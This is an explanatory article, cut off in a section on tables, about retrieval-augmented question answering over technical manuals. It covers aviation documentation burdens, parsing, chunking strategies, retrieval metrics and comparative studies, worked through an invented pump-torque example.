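# Question answering over technical manuals with retrieval-augmented generation: chunking, citations and unsupported answers

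## How a system answers questions from a manual

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions by combining a search engine with a language model. When someone asks a question, the search engine finds the best-matching passages in a document collection, and the model writes an answer from them, usually with numbered citations. Without the search, the model has only its parametric memory, meaning what it retained from training. Sharma's (2025) survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* links reliance on that memory to invented facts, particularly on questions that call for recent or specialised knowledge.

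Answers to questions about engineering documents usually need to be up to date and traceable to the manual. Manufacturers revise their manuals, and a model's training data may never have included the torque for one pump's bolts. The law can also require workers to follow the manual. *Technical Documentation Challenges in Aviation Maintenance* (Avers, Johnson and colleagues, 2012), the proceedings of a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) workshop, quotes the American rule that anyone who maintains an aircraft must follow the manufacturer's current manual or use other methods that the FAA accepts.

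### The cost of looking things up

In a 2008 overview of human factors for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, Alan Hobbs wrote that, according to the FAA, aircraft technicians spend 25 to 40 percent of their time "dealing with maintenance documentation", which presumably includes reading and paperwork as well as searching. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which describes a question-answering system for the Cessna 172 maintenance manual, cites Hobbs for a slightly different and often repeated figure, that technicians spend 20 to 40 percent of their time looking for information.

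Other estimates run lower and higher. Jo (2025), in *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (MRO stands for maintenance, repair and overhaul), cites field reports of up to 30 percent. For *Survey of Aviation Technical Manuals, Phase 2 Report*, Chaparro, Groff and colleagues (2002) collected 377 questionnaires for the FAA and interviewed staff at three facilities. Most technicians there guessed that searching could take up to half of the time spent on a job, depending on the job. The burden is clearly large, but these percentages are only estimates. At a workshop recorded by Avers and colleagues, a repair-company president said that work on one electrical connector on an Airbus A320 involved 73 references, which came to 6.25 pounds of paper.

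Some technicians skip the manual. In a European study cited in the ATSB overview, 34 percent of aircraft engineers acknowledged departing from the formal procedure on their most recent task. They usually said that there was an easier or quicker way, or that the procedure was unclear. Ha and colleagues add schedule pressure and technicians' confidence in their own experience as reasons. In another survey, about half of the airline technicians had consulted a "black book", a private notebook of maintenance data, within the previous six months. *Maintenance Briefing Notes* (2010), from the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, ranks failure to use documentation among the leading contributors to maintenance events and attributes most cases to the organisation rather than the individual.

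Failing to check a manual properly can have severe consequences. In 1990 a British Airways shift manager replaced a windscreen on a BAC-111 without thoroughly checking the manual or consulting the parts catalogue. He chose the new bolts by comparing them with an old one. Most were about 0.66 mm too narrow, and the windscreen blew out as the aircraft climbed, partially ejecting the pilot.

The technicians surveyed by Chaparro and colleagues complained mainly that manuals were hard to use. More than half said they rarely or never found errors in the text. A good search tool is an obvious remedy, but it has to meet a demanding standard of accuracy, because a system that misreports a manual replaces a slow but mostly accurate source with a fast one that may be unreliable.

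### What sets a manual apart from ordinary prose

Aircraft manuals follow a numbering scheme from the Air Transport Association (ATA). A section number has the form xx-yy-zz, for system, subsystem and unit, so landing gear is in chapter 32 of every manual that follows the scheme. Page numbers indicate the type of content. Pages 1 to 99 hold description and operation, and each kind of work, such as troubleshooting, servicing, or removal and installation, has its own block of a hundred pages.

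The scheme helps people who know it, but information can still be hard to find. Jo counts four to six levels between the top of the tree and a single task, with similarly named tasks such as "Brake Valve Removal" and "Brake Shuttle Valve Removal" in different branches. Some parts could belong in more than one chapter. Fuel tanks sit inside wings, for example, so a part may appear in a diagram in the fuel chapter while its description is in the wing chapter. Figure numbering also restarts in each chapter of the Cessna manual, so every chapter has a "Figure 201", and a program that hasn't kept the chapter number can't tell which one "refer to Figure 201" means.

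Procedures can also depend on text elsewhere in the manual. Chaparro and colleagues describe how writers usually set out a shared subtask once and refer to it from other places, sometimes calling for only a few of its steps. A caution may also appear far from the step it applies to. In the Cessna manual, the instructions for one avionics unit begin on page 333 of the PDF, followed by two figures, and the caution about installing the unit is on page 336. Ha and colleagues' system, which treated every page as a separate item, failed to find that caution.

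Working from only part of a procedure was dangerous before language models existed. In January 2003 a Beech 1900D crashed after takeoff from Charlotte, North Carolina, killing all 21 people aboard. It was overloaded and tail-heavy, and its elevator could not travel fully nose-down. A day earlier an engineer had adjusted the elevator cables using only some steps of the rigging procedure, although the manufacturer specified the full procedure. The steps he skipped included a cross-check of elevator position that might have revealed the fault.

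In a table, a number's position connects it to a part and a condition, and a program that extracts only the words can lose that connection. Diagrams also convey meaning through layout, and they contain little text to search. Names are unreliable too, because manufacturers may use different names for the same part, such as "washer" and "spacer", and part numbers change when a new part replaces an old one.

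Unlike ordinary prose, a passage in a manual can be accurate but not apply to the reader's own machine, serial number or manual revision. In aviation, whether a passage applies is called effectivity. Two aircraft of the same model can leave the factory with different components and differ further after later modifications, so a repair shop may need different instructions for each. The two problems that technicians raised most often with Chaparro and colleagues were determining effectivity and finding the procedure within the ATA chapters.

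### One question through the pipeline

An invented example combines several of these features. In a pump manual's table of tightening torques, the value for the mounting bolts is 45 newton-metres (N·m) on pumps up to serial number 1500 and 60 N·m on later ones. According to a note elsewhere in the manual, the torque should be 20 percent lower if the threads are lubricated. A superseded revision, still in the company's files, lists 50 N·m for all pumps. A mechanic with pump 1620 and lubricated threads asks what torque to use. The right answer is 60 × 0.8 = 48 N·m.

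The system does most of its work before anyone asks a question. The first stage, parsing, turns the PDF into text that a program can search. *LLM-Assisted Question-Answering on Technical Documents Using Structured Data-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Sobhan and Haque, 2025) describes a pipeline that uses optical character recognition to convert scanned pages into text. An image model locates the tables, and a language model rewrites each row as a sentence, because a table with grouped columns otherwise becomes a run of words in which headings and entries look alike. The pump's table would become something like "For serial numbers 1501 and above, the mounting bolts take 60 N·m." If the parser attaches 60 to the wrong range of serial numbers, later stages that work from the extracted text cannot detect the error.

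The next stage cuts the text into chunks, which are the pieces that the system indexes, retrieves and gives to the model as single units. Sobhan and Haque use a fixed length of 512 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. The position of the cuts determines whether the lubrication note is in the same chunk as the torque table.

An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers, which the system stores in an index. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together, so the system embeds the mechanic's question in the same way and looks for the nearest chunks, a method called dense retrieval. Keyword retrieval, the older alternative, looks for words that the question and a chunk share, and usually scores the matches with a formula called BM25, which gives rare words more weight than common ones.

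Jo compared keyword and dense retrieval on 49,643 machine-written queries about 8,229 Boeing 737 maintenance tasks, matching each query against task titles and chapter headings only. Keyword retrieval placed the right task among the first five results for 73 percent of queries, and dense retrieval did so for 85 percent. Much of the difference came from typing errors. On correctly typed queries to the maintenance manual, keyword retrieval scored 88 percent and dense retrieval 91 percent. Typing errors lowered those scores to 63 and 79 percent.

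Retrieval has to be fast, which makes it rough, so a slower model called a reranker then compares each candidate with the question and improves the order of the shortlist. Sobhan and Haque retrieve ten chunks and keep three. Jo gives a language model the fifty best candidates and has it return only their numbers in a new order. With the largest model Jo tried, the share of queries that had the right task ranked first rose from 61 to 79 percent.

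The surviving chunks go into the prompt, the text that the model receives. A typical prompt contains the question, the numbered passages, and an instruction to answer only from them, to cite them by number, and to state when they do not contain the answer (a refusal). Sharma gives the standard formula for the whole process:

P(y | x) ≈ Σ P(y | x, dᵢ) · P(dᵢ | x), summed over the top k passages

Here x is the question, y an answer and dᵢ one retrieved passage. The first factor is how likely the model is to write that answer given the passage, and the second is how relevant the search judges the passage to be. The answer therefore depends on both the search and the model, and a capable model cannot make up for a passage that the search did not retrieve. Systems built on chat models rarely compute the sum, and instead give the model all the passages at once. The pump question requires this because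 the model needs both the table and the note to get 48.

If the system works correctly, the mechanic sees "48 N·m", with one marker pointing to the table and another to the note. The model generally produces these markers the same way as the rest of its text, so a marker does not prove where the number came from.

Some systems find the relevant part of the manual without generating an answer. According to Jo, aviation rules require technicians to read the certified manual, even when a rewritten version means the same, so Jo's system shows a ranked list of tasks and opens the chosen one in the official viewer. Ten licensed technicians who tried it found the right task among the first ten results in 91 percent of searches, in 18 seconds on average. They estimated that a lookup usually takes them about 6 minutes, and took 15 when they were juniors. The real saving is probably smaller than the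 difference between these times, because the technicians recalled their usual times while the system's time was logged, and they had seen the official task title before rephrasing it. Even so, only a very large error would eliminate the gap.

### Scoring the search

Suppose the search returns five passages for the pump question, in this order.

| Rank | Passage | Needed for the answer? |
|---|---|---|
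| 1 | Superseded revision: 50 N·m | No |
| 2 | Current torque table | Yes |
| 3 | General description of the pump | No |
| 4 | Note on lubricated threads | Yes |
| 5 | Removal procedure | No |

Recall@k is the share of the needed passages that appear among the first k results. In this list, recall@1 is 0, recall@3 is one half and recall@5 is 1. When each question needs only one passage, the average recall@k is the share of questions for which the search found that passage in the first k results. Jo reports this as Hit@k.

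Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on the rank of the first needed passage. That passage is ranked second here, so the reciprocal rank is 1/2. MRR is the average of the reciprocal ranks over all the test questions. If a second question had its passage ranked first, the MRR for the two questions would be (1/2 + 1) / 2 = 0.75.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) counts every needed passage but gives less weight to those further down. A passage with relevance grade rel at rank i scores (2^rel − 1) / log₂(i + 1). If needed passages have a grade of 1 and the rest 0, the needed passages at ranks 2 and 4 score 0.63 and 0.43, a total of 1.06. The ideal order, with both at the top, would score 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the nDCG@5 is 1.06 / 1.63 = 0.65.

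The choice of metric matters for manuals because reciprocal rank can miss the loss of a needed passage. If the lubrication note were missing from the list, the reciprocal rank would still be 1/2, but the retrieved documents would lead the model to the wrong answer, 60 N·m. A system that passed only the first three results to the model would make the same mistake. Recall over all the needed passages would be lower in both cases, provided that the test set marks the note as needed.

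On the 961-page Cessna manual, Ha and colleagues measured recall@1 of 69 percent, recall@3 of 88 percent and recall@5 of 93 percent, with an nDCG@5 of 0.83. A language model wrote their 400 test questions from the manual, and specialists, including two certified technicians, reviewed them. These questions are probably closer to the manual's wording than a mechanic's would be, so the scores may be somewhat higher than they would be in practice.

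In one of the few retrieval misses, the system was asked how to remove a VHF antenna. It retrieved five pages, including the installation diagram, but not the preceding page, which contained the procedure. The model still wrote a fluent five-step procedure from the diagrams. Its answer omitted the manual's first step, setting the MASTER switch to OFF, and listed disconnecting the cable before removing the screws, the reverse of the manual's order.

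### Wrong, unsupported, or about another pump

Good retrieval scores do not guarantee good answers. Ha and colleagues graded answers by semantic similarity, a measure of how closely an answer matches a reference answer in meaning, and reported an average of 87 percent. But one answer that gave the right torque range for a tube fitting also scored 87 percent, because it was wordier than the reference. Semantic similarity is also unlikely to distinguish "48 N·m" from "60 N·m" in otherwise identical sentences.

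An answer to the mechanic with pump 1620 can fail in different ways. Suppose the system replies "72 N·m" and cites both the table and the note. That answer is wrong because the model added 20 percent instead of subtracting it, even though it had the necessary information.

Suppose the system replies "48 N·m" and cites the removal procedure, which contains no torque values. The answer is correct but unsupported, because the cited passage does not establish it. A mechanic who opens the cited page cannot tell from it whether the figure is correct.

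A reply of "50 N·m" that cites the superseded revision is supported, because the passage gives that figure for those bolts, but it does not apply to pump 1620. The same is true of "36 N·m", worked out correctly from the note and the table's row for older pumps. A check that only compares the answer with the cited text would pass both wrong figures.

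## The chunk: how to divide a manual for retrieval

How a system divides a manual affects both the search and the answer. A short chunk has a precise embedding but may leave out a condition that changes the answer. A long chunk is more likely to be complete, but its embedding blends several subjects and its text takes up more of the prompt.

Suppose section 6.3 of the pump manual, "Mounting the pump", is 2,400 characters long, or about 400 words. The torque table takes up the first 600 characters and the installation steps the next 1,700. The last 100 hold the lubrication note: "If the threads are lubricated, reduce the values above by 20 percent." Answering the mechanic's question requires both the table and the note.

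### Where to cut

The simplest method splits the text into fixed-size windows, regardless of content. If each window is W characters long and shares its last O characters with the next, a new window starts every W − O characters. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents* (Taiwo and Yusoff, 2026) used 512-character windows with an overlap of 128 on documents from Nigeria LNG, a liquefied natural gas producer, so a new window started every 384 characters. If the first window starts at the top of section 6.3, it ends inside the torque table. The second runs from character 384 to 896 and contains the table's last row, the one for pumps after serial number 1500, without the column headings. The lubrication note is in the sixth window.

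Overlap guarantees that a passage appears whole in at least one window only if the passage is no longer than the overlap. The 100-character note will therefore appear whole, but the 600-character table may not. Guaranteeing that the table and the note appear together would require an overlap as long as the whole section.

Recursive splitting divides text at natural breaks, using an ordered list of separators, typically a blank line, a line break, a space and finally any character. The program splits the text at blank lines first. If a piece is still over the size limit, it splits that piece at line breaks, and so on down the list. Many versions then join neighbouring pieces while they fit within the limit. With Taiwo and Yusoff's limit of 1,024 characters, the torque table would stay whole, but the note would be in a later chunk.

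Semantic chunking looks for changes of subject. An embedding model turns each sentence into an embedding x, and the program calculates the cosine similarity of each neighbouring pair:

sim(i, i+1) = (xᵢ · xᵢ₊₁) / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xᵢ₊₁‖)

The value is close to 1 when two sentences have similar meanings. The program cuts wherever the value falls below a threshold, either a fixed number or a percentile, such as the 5th percentile of similarities in the document. A table of torques has little in common with an instruction to lift the pump into place, so this method would probably cut between the table and the steps and leave the note on the other side of the cut.

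Splitting at headings follows the author's own divisions. Section 6.3 becomes one chunk, and in this example no other method keeps its table and note together. The program first has to find the headings, and many PDFs do not label them. For nuclear engineering handbooks, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, took the most common font size in the first fifteen pages as the body text size. Their program accepted a line as a heading if it was at least 0.8 points larger than body text and either matched the table of contents or began with a section number.

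Sections also vary widely in length, so some systems set limits. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) split sections longer than 350 tokens and merged those shorter than 60. In English, 350 tokens is roughly 1,400 characters, so even a heading-based splitter with that limit would cut section 6.3 in two and separate the note from the table.

### Restoring what a cut removes

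Late chunking reverses the usual order of work. Ordinarily the program cuts the text and then embeds each chunk on its own. The embedding model produces one list of numbers for every token, and many models average these lists to get the chunk's embedding. In late chunking, the model processes the whole document, or as much of it as fits, before the program makes any cuts. The program then averages the token embeddings h within each chunk:

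e(chunk) = (1/n) Σ hₜ, summed over the n tokens t in the chunk

The averaging is the same as before, but each hₜ now also reflects text outside the chunk. The lubrication note never mentions torque or bolts, but with late chunking its embedding would carry some trace of the torque table above it, so a question about torque should match it better. The chunk's text does not change, however, and the system still has to retrieve the note and the table separately.

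Contextual retrieval, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, instead adds text to each chunk. A language model receives the document and one chunk, and writes a sentence or two explaining how the chunk fits into the document. The program puts this text in front of the chunk before embedding it. For the note, the text might be "This applies to the mounting-bolt torques in section 6.3." A cheaper version uses the heading path, such as "Pump manual > Installation > Mounting the pump". Either addition makes the note easier to find and to understand on its own, but the note and the table remain separate chunks.

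Another approach is to search small chunks but give the model the larger section, or parent, that contains them. If the table row for later pumps matches the mechanic's question, the model receives all of section 6.3, including the note. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) compared 36 methods, including a version of this approach with 500-token parents and 100-token children. It scored only the search, so it did not measure how much the extra text improves an answer.

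All this assumes that the note is in the same section as the table. If it is in a chapter of general instructions fifty pages earlier, no chunking method will put the note and the table in the same chunk, and the parent section will not contain the note either. The search then has to find both passages, as is often necessary with manuals.

### The Nigeria LNG study

Taiwo and Yusoff's comparison is one of the few on industrial documents. They randomly selected 60 of one company's documents, 20 of each of three types: mostly text, such as safety procedures; mostly tables, such as design changes and compliance reports; and piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show how a plant's pipes, valves and instruments connect. They used Microsoft's document-reading software to convert everything to Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings and tables. They then divided the same text in four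 ways and searched each version by dense retrieval, using the same embedding model each time.

A language model drafted 60 queries under human supervision. For each query, human graders scored the pooled top ten results from every method, giving each chunk 0 if it was irrelevant, 1 if partly relevant and 2 if it contained everything needed for the answer.

| Method | MRR | nDCG@5 | F1@5 | Chunks | Average search time |
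|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed windows | 0.575 | 0.326 | 0.183 | 4,014 | 510 ms |
| Recursive | 0.589 | 0.353 | 0.184 | 2,637 | 567 ms |
| Semantic | 0.557 | 0.270 | 0.167 | 10,685 | 846 ms |
| Headings | 0.644 | 0.361 | 0.152 | 911 | 431 ms |

Splitting at headings had a significantly higher MRR than every other method. Its lead over recursive splitting on nDCG was not significant. On F1, it came last. F1 combines recall R with precision P, the share of retrieved chunks that are relevant:

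F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Taiwo and Yusoff conclude that preserving structure is essential in specialised fields. Their results favour splitting at headings, but the methods produced chunks of very different lengths. The fixed windows advanced 384 characters at a time, so the 4,014 windows covered about 1.5 million characters. Dividing that total by the number of chunks from each of the other methods gives an average of about 1,700 characters for a heading chunk and 140 for a semantic one. Five retrieved chunks therefore contained roughly 8,500 characters with headings, 2,560 with fixed windows and 700 with semantic chunking.

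The same number of chunks therefore held very different amounts of text. A chunk of 1,700 characters is much more likely than one of 512 to contain everything needed for an answer, and so to earn the top grade. The fixed windows, at about 85 words each, were also too short for many tables and procedures. The study shows that whole sections make better search results than very short windows, but not whether this is because of where the text was cut or simply because the chunks were longer.

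The F1 scores have the opposite bias. Suppose one section answers a query and the search returns five chunks. If the manual is divided by headings, the section is one relevant chunk, and a search that finds it has a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33. If fixed windows divide the same section into four relevant chunks and the search finds three, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. The F1 score is twice as high, although the search misses a quarter of the section.

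Semantic chunking may have done badly because of its threshold setting. Taiwo and Yusoff report "a percentile threshold of 0.8". If that meant cutting at the largest fifth of the changes in meaning, chunks would average about five sentences, but the average of 140 characters is closer to one sentence. Some software uses a percentile scale of 0 to 100, on which 0.8 would produce a cut after almost every sentence. This explanation is an inference from the chunk count, but it is a reason not to judge the method by this result alone.

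On the piping diagrams, splitting at headings had an MRR of 0.106, fixed windows and semantic chunking each had 0.070, and recursive splitting had 0.049. A search that always put the first relevant chunk in tenth place would score 0.1. Taiwo and Yusoff note that the small number of diagram documents limited the scores any method could reach, so the figures may exaggerate how poorly the methods performed. Even so, text extraction can preserve a valve's label while losing the lines that connect the valve to a pump, and no chunking method can restore them. Some systems search images of the pages instead.

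### When the chunks are the same length

To separate the effect of where a document is cut from the effect of chunk length, Kuehlkamp and colleagues set each document's fixed windows to the average length of its section-based chunks, about 250 tokens. They used 200 long Wikipedia articles with 951 machine-written queries, and 1,585 research papers with 4,303 questions from human readers. Their score resembles nDCG@10 but counts each part of the needed text only once, so a method cannot gain by returning the same evidence in several chunks.

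Moving the cuts to section boundaries raised the score from about 0.36 to 0.40 on Wikipedia and from 0.098 to 0.117 on the papers. Adding the heading path raised each score by a further 0.01. As a placebo, the researchers gave chunks heading paths from other documents. These false headings did not improve the score on Wikipedia and lowered it on the papers, so the benefit came from the content of the headings rather than from the extra words alone.

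These gains are small, and the researchers had specified the heading-path comparison in advance but not the comparison of cuts. However, the direction was the same for both collections and for a smaller embedding model, so length probably explains only part of the Nigerian result.

In this experiment, the researchers removed the original headings and had a language model work out the section boundaries. The original headings did slightly better on Wikipedia, by 0.013, and no better on the papers. Reconstructing headings with a language model is therefore a reasonable option for a scanned manual whose headings the parser cannot recover.

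Kuehlkamp and colleagues also tested choosing the most promising sections first and searching only within them, a shortcut that might seem natural for a manual with numbered chapters. It lowered the score on both collections because the first step often discarded every section with the needed evidence. It kept such a section for only 60 to 68 percent of queries on Wikipedia and 17 to 20 percent on the larger collection of papers. A reranker recovered most of the loss on the papers but little of it on Wikipedia.

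### Tables and engineering documents

Where a document is cut matters more when it contains tables. *Comparing Chunking and Embedding Strategies for Turkish RAG Systems* (Türkel, Korkmaz and Bayrak, 2026) tested three chunking methods with five embedding models and two language models, using 300 questions about three institutional documents. Another model graded all 9,000 answers. With a layout-aware parser that kept tables whole, 74 percent of answers were correct, against 66 percent with semantic chunking and 64 percent with fixed-length chunks. The parser's lead over fixed-length chunks was 17 points on questions about tables. On the document that was mostly text, the three methods were within 2.1 points.

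Length confounds this comparison too, because the layout-aware chunks averaged 3,195 characters and the fixed-length ones 1,451, and the system retrieved the same number of each. But length cannot explain everything, because the semantic chunks were the shortest, at 1,019 characters, and still beat the fixed-length ones by about 8 points on table questions. A badly placed cut can leave a number without its row or column heading, as it did with the last row of the pump's torque table.

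Splitting by structure does not always give better retrieval than splitting by length. *MultiDocFusion* (2026), which proposes a chunking method for long industrial documents, also compares simpler methods on four sets of questions. With three chunks retrieved, splitting by length had higher recall than splitting by structure on all four sets, with 0.67 against 0.59 on one and only 0.92 against 0.90 on another. The experiments used optical character recognition, and errors in recovering the structure may have lowered recall for splitting by structure. For example, a program that mistakes a table entry for a heading will split the table at that entry.

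Hwang and colleagues compared two ways of chunking engineering handbooks, although these teach theory rather than describe procedures. They gave a model 697 multiple-choice questions from the US examination for nuclear reactor operators, with four chunks retrieved by keyword. The model answered 64.6 percent correctly with sections averaging 1,435 characters and 62.3 percent with 1,000-character windows. After the researchers trained it on 3,577 other examination questions with worked explanations, it scored higher with the windows, at 79.8 percent compared with 77.6 percent for the sections.

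Each difference is about 15 questions, and Hwang and colleagues did not test whether either was significant, so the reversal may be due to chance. Sections also gave the models more text than windows did. Four sections of average length came to about 5,700 characters and four windows to only 4,000, both under the 7,000-character limit. The extra text may have helped the untrained model more, since it had more to learn from the handbooks. The chunking method mattered much less than access to the handbooks, which raised the untrained model's score by more than 10 points.

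### Why the general comparisons disagree

Shaukat and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 36 chunking methods, five embedding models and texts from six fields, including law, physics and agriculture. A language model graded how well each retrieved chunk supported a reference answer. The best method, which groups two paragraphs at a time, had an average nDCG@5 of 0.459, compared with 0.244 for fixed-size character windows. The top result fully supported the answer for 24 percent of queries with paragraph groups, but only 2 to 3 percent with fixed-size windows.

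The fixed windows that did so badly here were only 100 characters long, or about 17 words. A second fixed-size baseline used 50 tokens, or about 200 characters. The questions often required information from several places, so such a short window could rarely contain a complete answer. The comparison shows that extremely short chunks work badly, but it provides little evidence about the windows of several hundred tokens that many real systems use.

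The best method also depended on the subject. Paragraph groups did best on law and mathematics, where arguments run across paragraphs, while chunks that varied between 50 and 200 tokens did best on biology, physics and health. Manuals contain both kinds of material, with procedures that run for pages and specifications in which each line can be understood on its own.

Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?*, tested fixed windows more fairly, using 512 tokens with an overlap of 25. They compared eight methods on web pages and Wikipedia, using three embedding models and collections of up to 6 million documents. The methods that needed more computation rarely brought consistent gains. Fixed windows and sentence-based chunks performed well, and adding the document's title to each chunk improved results in many settings with little extra computation.

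With one embedding model, the lead of fixed windows over semantic chunking grew with the size of the collection. On 10,000 web pages, fixed windows had a recall@100 of 82.7 percent and semantic chunking 80.0 percent. On a million pages, the figures were 57.1 and 48.0 percent. But the researchers counted a search as successful if it found the right document, whereas a mechanic who already has the right manual needs to find the right passage in it.

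That difference can reverse the ranking of methods. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared searches for the right document in a collection with searches for the right passage in a single book. For collections, simple splits into paragraphs or fixed windows did best overall. For books, the best method used a language model to split the text where the topic changed. With one embedding model, this method scored 0.56 on books, compared with 0.46 for paragraphs.

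The contrast between searching a collection and searching within a book was sharpest for late chunking. Across Zhou and colleagues' four embedding models, it improved searches of collections by an average of 3 to 6 percent, but it worsened searches within a book by an average of 4 percent with one model and 53 percent with another. The researchers suggest that context from the whole book makes its chunks resemble one another, so the search has more trouble telling them apart. Chunks from a 900-page manual with dozens of similarly named tasks already resemble one another. However, the test used novels and other literary works, so the size of the effect on manuals is unknown.

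The effect of late chunking also depends on the embedding model. In *Reconstructing Context*, Merola and Singh (2025) tested it on medical documents with fixed chunks of 512 characters. Three embedding models improved slightly, the best of them from an nDCG@5 of 0.261 to 0.280, but a fourth, BGE-M3, fell from 0.246 to 0.070. BGE-M3 may not be suited to averaging token embeddings, a condition Zhou and colleagues set for including a model. On another dataset, where each document was a short passage, late chunking lowered a different model's score from 0.630 to 0.503.

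Merola and Singh also compared late chunking with contextual retrieval, which scored slightly higher (0.317 against 0.309). The difference is too small to mean much, because memory limits had reduced that test to 50 queries and about 300 documents. The contextual version also used keyword search and a reranker, so its higher score cannot be attributed to the added sentences alone.

Larger tests give added context sentences only modest support. In Kuehlkamp and colleagues' experiment, the sentences improved the scores of fixed windows, but these still scored below plain section-based chunks. The sentences also take up space. When the researchers limited retrieved text to 512 tokens, including the added sentences, fixed windows did better without them. Caspari and colleagues estimated that writing the sentences for 10,000 Wikipedia articles would cost $9.60 to $14.73. Most companies could afford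 that, but manuals are much longer than encyclopedia articles, and every revision would require new sentences.

### Overlap and chunk size

Bennani and Moslonka (2026) ran the clearest test of overlap in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*. They used questions with short answers in Wikipedia, chunks of 50 to 500 tokens, and an overlap of either zero or 20 percent. Their system added results to the prompt in order up to a set number of tokens, rather than a set number of chunks, so every method supplied the same amount of text.

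Overlap made no measurable difference to the share of exactly correct answers, which changed by no more than 0.1 percentage points, but it did enlarge the index. If each chunk shares a fraction r of its text with the next, the number of chunks grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r), so an overlap of 20 percent makes the index 25 percent larger. Amiri and Bocklitz (2025), in *Chunk Twice, Embed Once*, found that average retrieval scores on chemistry texts fell as overlap increased, for most of the chunk sizes they examined.

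These results may not apply fully to manuals. The answer to a short factual question is often a name or date in a single sentence, so a cut between sentences rarely damages it. In a manual, a warning and the step it applies to may be in separate sentences, and a cut between them matters more. Bennani and Moslonka recommend checking their findings on technical documentation. In Shaukat and colleagues' comparison, the best-performing chunks were groups of paragraphs that shared every paragraph with a neighbouring chunk. The study did not test the same groups without overlap, so it is unclear whether the overlap helped.

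The best chunk size depends on the question. *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency* (2026) reports that sizes between 64 and 2,048 tokens performed almost equally when averaged over all queries, but factual questions did best with 128-token chunks, and results for research questions kept improving up to 2,048. A question about a bolt's torque resembles a factual question, while a request for a removal procedure is closer to a research question. Passing on the parent section is meant to serve both, because the system can search for the precise row and still give the model the surrounding instructions.

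Bennani and Moslonka found that answers got worse when the prompt contained more than about 2,500 tokens of retrieved text. At 10,000 tokens, one measure of quality had fallen by 4 to 5 percent. Their model was small and dates from 2024, and they warn that this threshold varies between models. More text also made the model less likely to answer that the context was insufficient, which it did for about 30 percent of questions with 500 tokens and 11 percent with 10,000.

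### A starting point for manuals

For a manual with reliable headings, evidence from the Nigerian study, the length-matched experiment and the Turkish study favours splitting at the headings, keeping tables whole and adding the heading path to each chunk. If the manual is a poor scan, a team should first check that the parser finds the real headings. If it doesn't, recursive splitting into chunks of a few hundred tokens is a safe alternative.

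Long sections still have to be split at some maximum length, which can again separate a value from its condition. The natural remedy is to give the model the whole parent section when one of its chunks matches. The argument for this comes mostly from how manuals are organized, since the studies here barely tested it. A twenty-page parent section would also fill the prompt with irrelevant steps. One compromise is to pass on the matching chunk with any notes, cautions and table headings from its section.

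There is little reason to start with semantic chunking, which requires extra computation and rarely did better than simple methods. Late chunking is risky for searches within one long manual. Context sentences are worth trying after heading paths, which take almost no extra work to add. Overlap is mostly unnecessary with heading-based chunks, but with fixed windows a small overlap is an easy precaution against splitting short notes and cautions, even though average scores show no benefit.

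### Testing on a company's own documents

These are only defaults, because none of the studies used both a maintenance manual and real questions from mechanics. A team can run its own test with fairly little effort. The questions should come from the people who use the manual, in their own words rather than a language model's, and should include some whose answers have exceptions and some that require several passages.

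For each question, someone who knows the equipment should mark the evidence in the manual's text rather than in the chunks, so that the same markings work for every chunking method. *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (2026) uses a suitable format, in which human annotators record the character positions of one or more passages that together are sufficient to answer the question. A question can have alternative sets of passages. The annotators also label each version of a document separately, so the markings show whether a revision still answers the question. For the pump, the set would contain the torque table and the lubrication note from the current revision.

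The comparison should give each method the same amount of text, say 2,500 tokens, and count any added headings or context sentences towards it. Kuehlkamp and colleagues' score offers a way to measure how much of the evidence the search has found. If a question has S marked passages, chunk cᵢ earns

gain(cᵢ) = (1/S) Σⱼ (newly covered characters of passage j) / (length of passage j)

The pump question needs two passages, the table and the note, so S is 2. A chunk with the whole table adds 0.5, a second copy of the table adds nothing, and the note adds the other 0.5. Long and short passages have equal weight, which matters when a 100-character note changes a 600-character table. The total reaches 1 only if the retrieved text contains all the evidence, so the most useful single result is the share of questions with a total of 1.

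Measures that penalize retrieving irrelevant text can be misleading. The database company Chroma proposes a score that divides the amount of text that is both retrieved and relevant by the amount that is either. If the search returns the whole of section 6.3, 700 of its 2,400 characters are relevant and the score is 0.29. If the search returns only the torque table, the score rises to 600/700, or 0.86, but without the other 100 relevant characters the mechanic gets the wrong torque. The score is better suited to choosing between methods that find all the evidence equally often.

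Small test sets also make chance differences look real. Suppose two methods give different results on 10 of 100 questions, and one wins 8 of those 10. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 11 percent of the time. For a split of 9 to 1, the figure is about 2 percent. Reading the questions on which the methods differ is often more informative than comparing totals, because it shows whether the losing method cut a table, dropped a caution or retrieved the wrong revision.

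The team should use the same embedding model throughout the comparison, then repeat the test with at least one other model. In Türkel and colleagues' study, the embedding model that did best with layout-aware chunks was the weakest of the four modern models when the chunks had a fixed length. A new parser, embedding model or language model is therefore a reason to rerun the test.

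## Tables, diagrams and pages searched as images

Chunking starts from text that a parser has already extracted, and extraction may have removed the table layout that gives the numbers their meaning. Suppose the pump's torque table has a second column for cover bolts, which take 20 N·m on every pump, and the manual prints the 20 once, in a cell that spans both rows.

| Serial number | Mounting bolts (N·m) | Cover bolts (N·m) |
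|---|---|---|
| Up to 1500 | 45 | 20 (one cell for both rows) |
| 1501 and above | 60 | |

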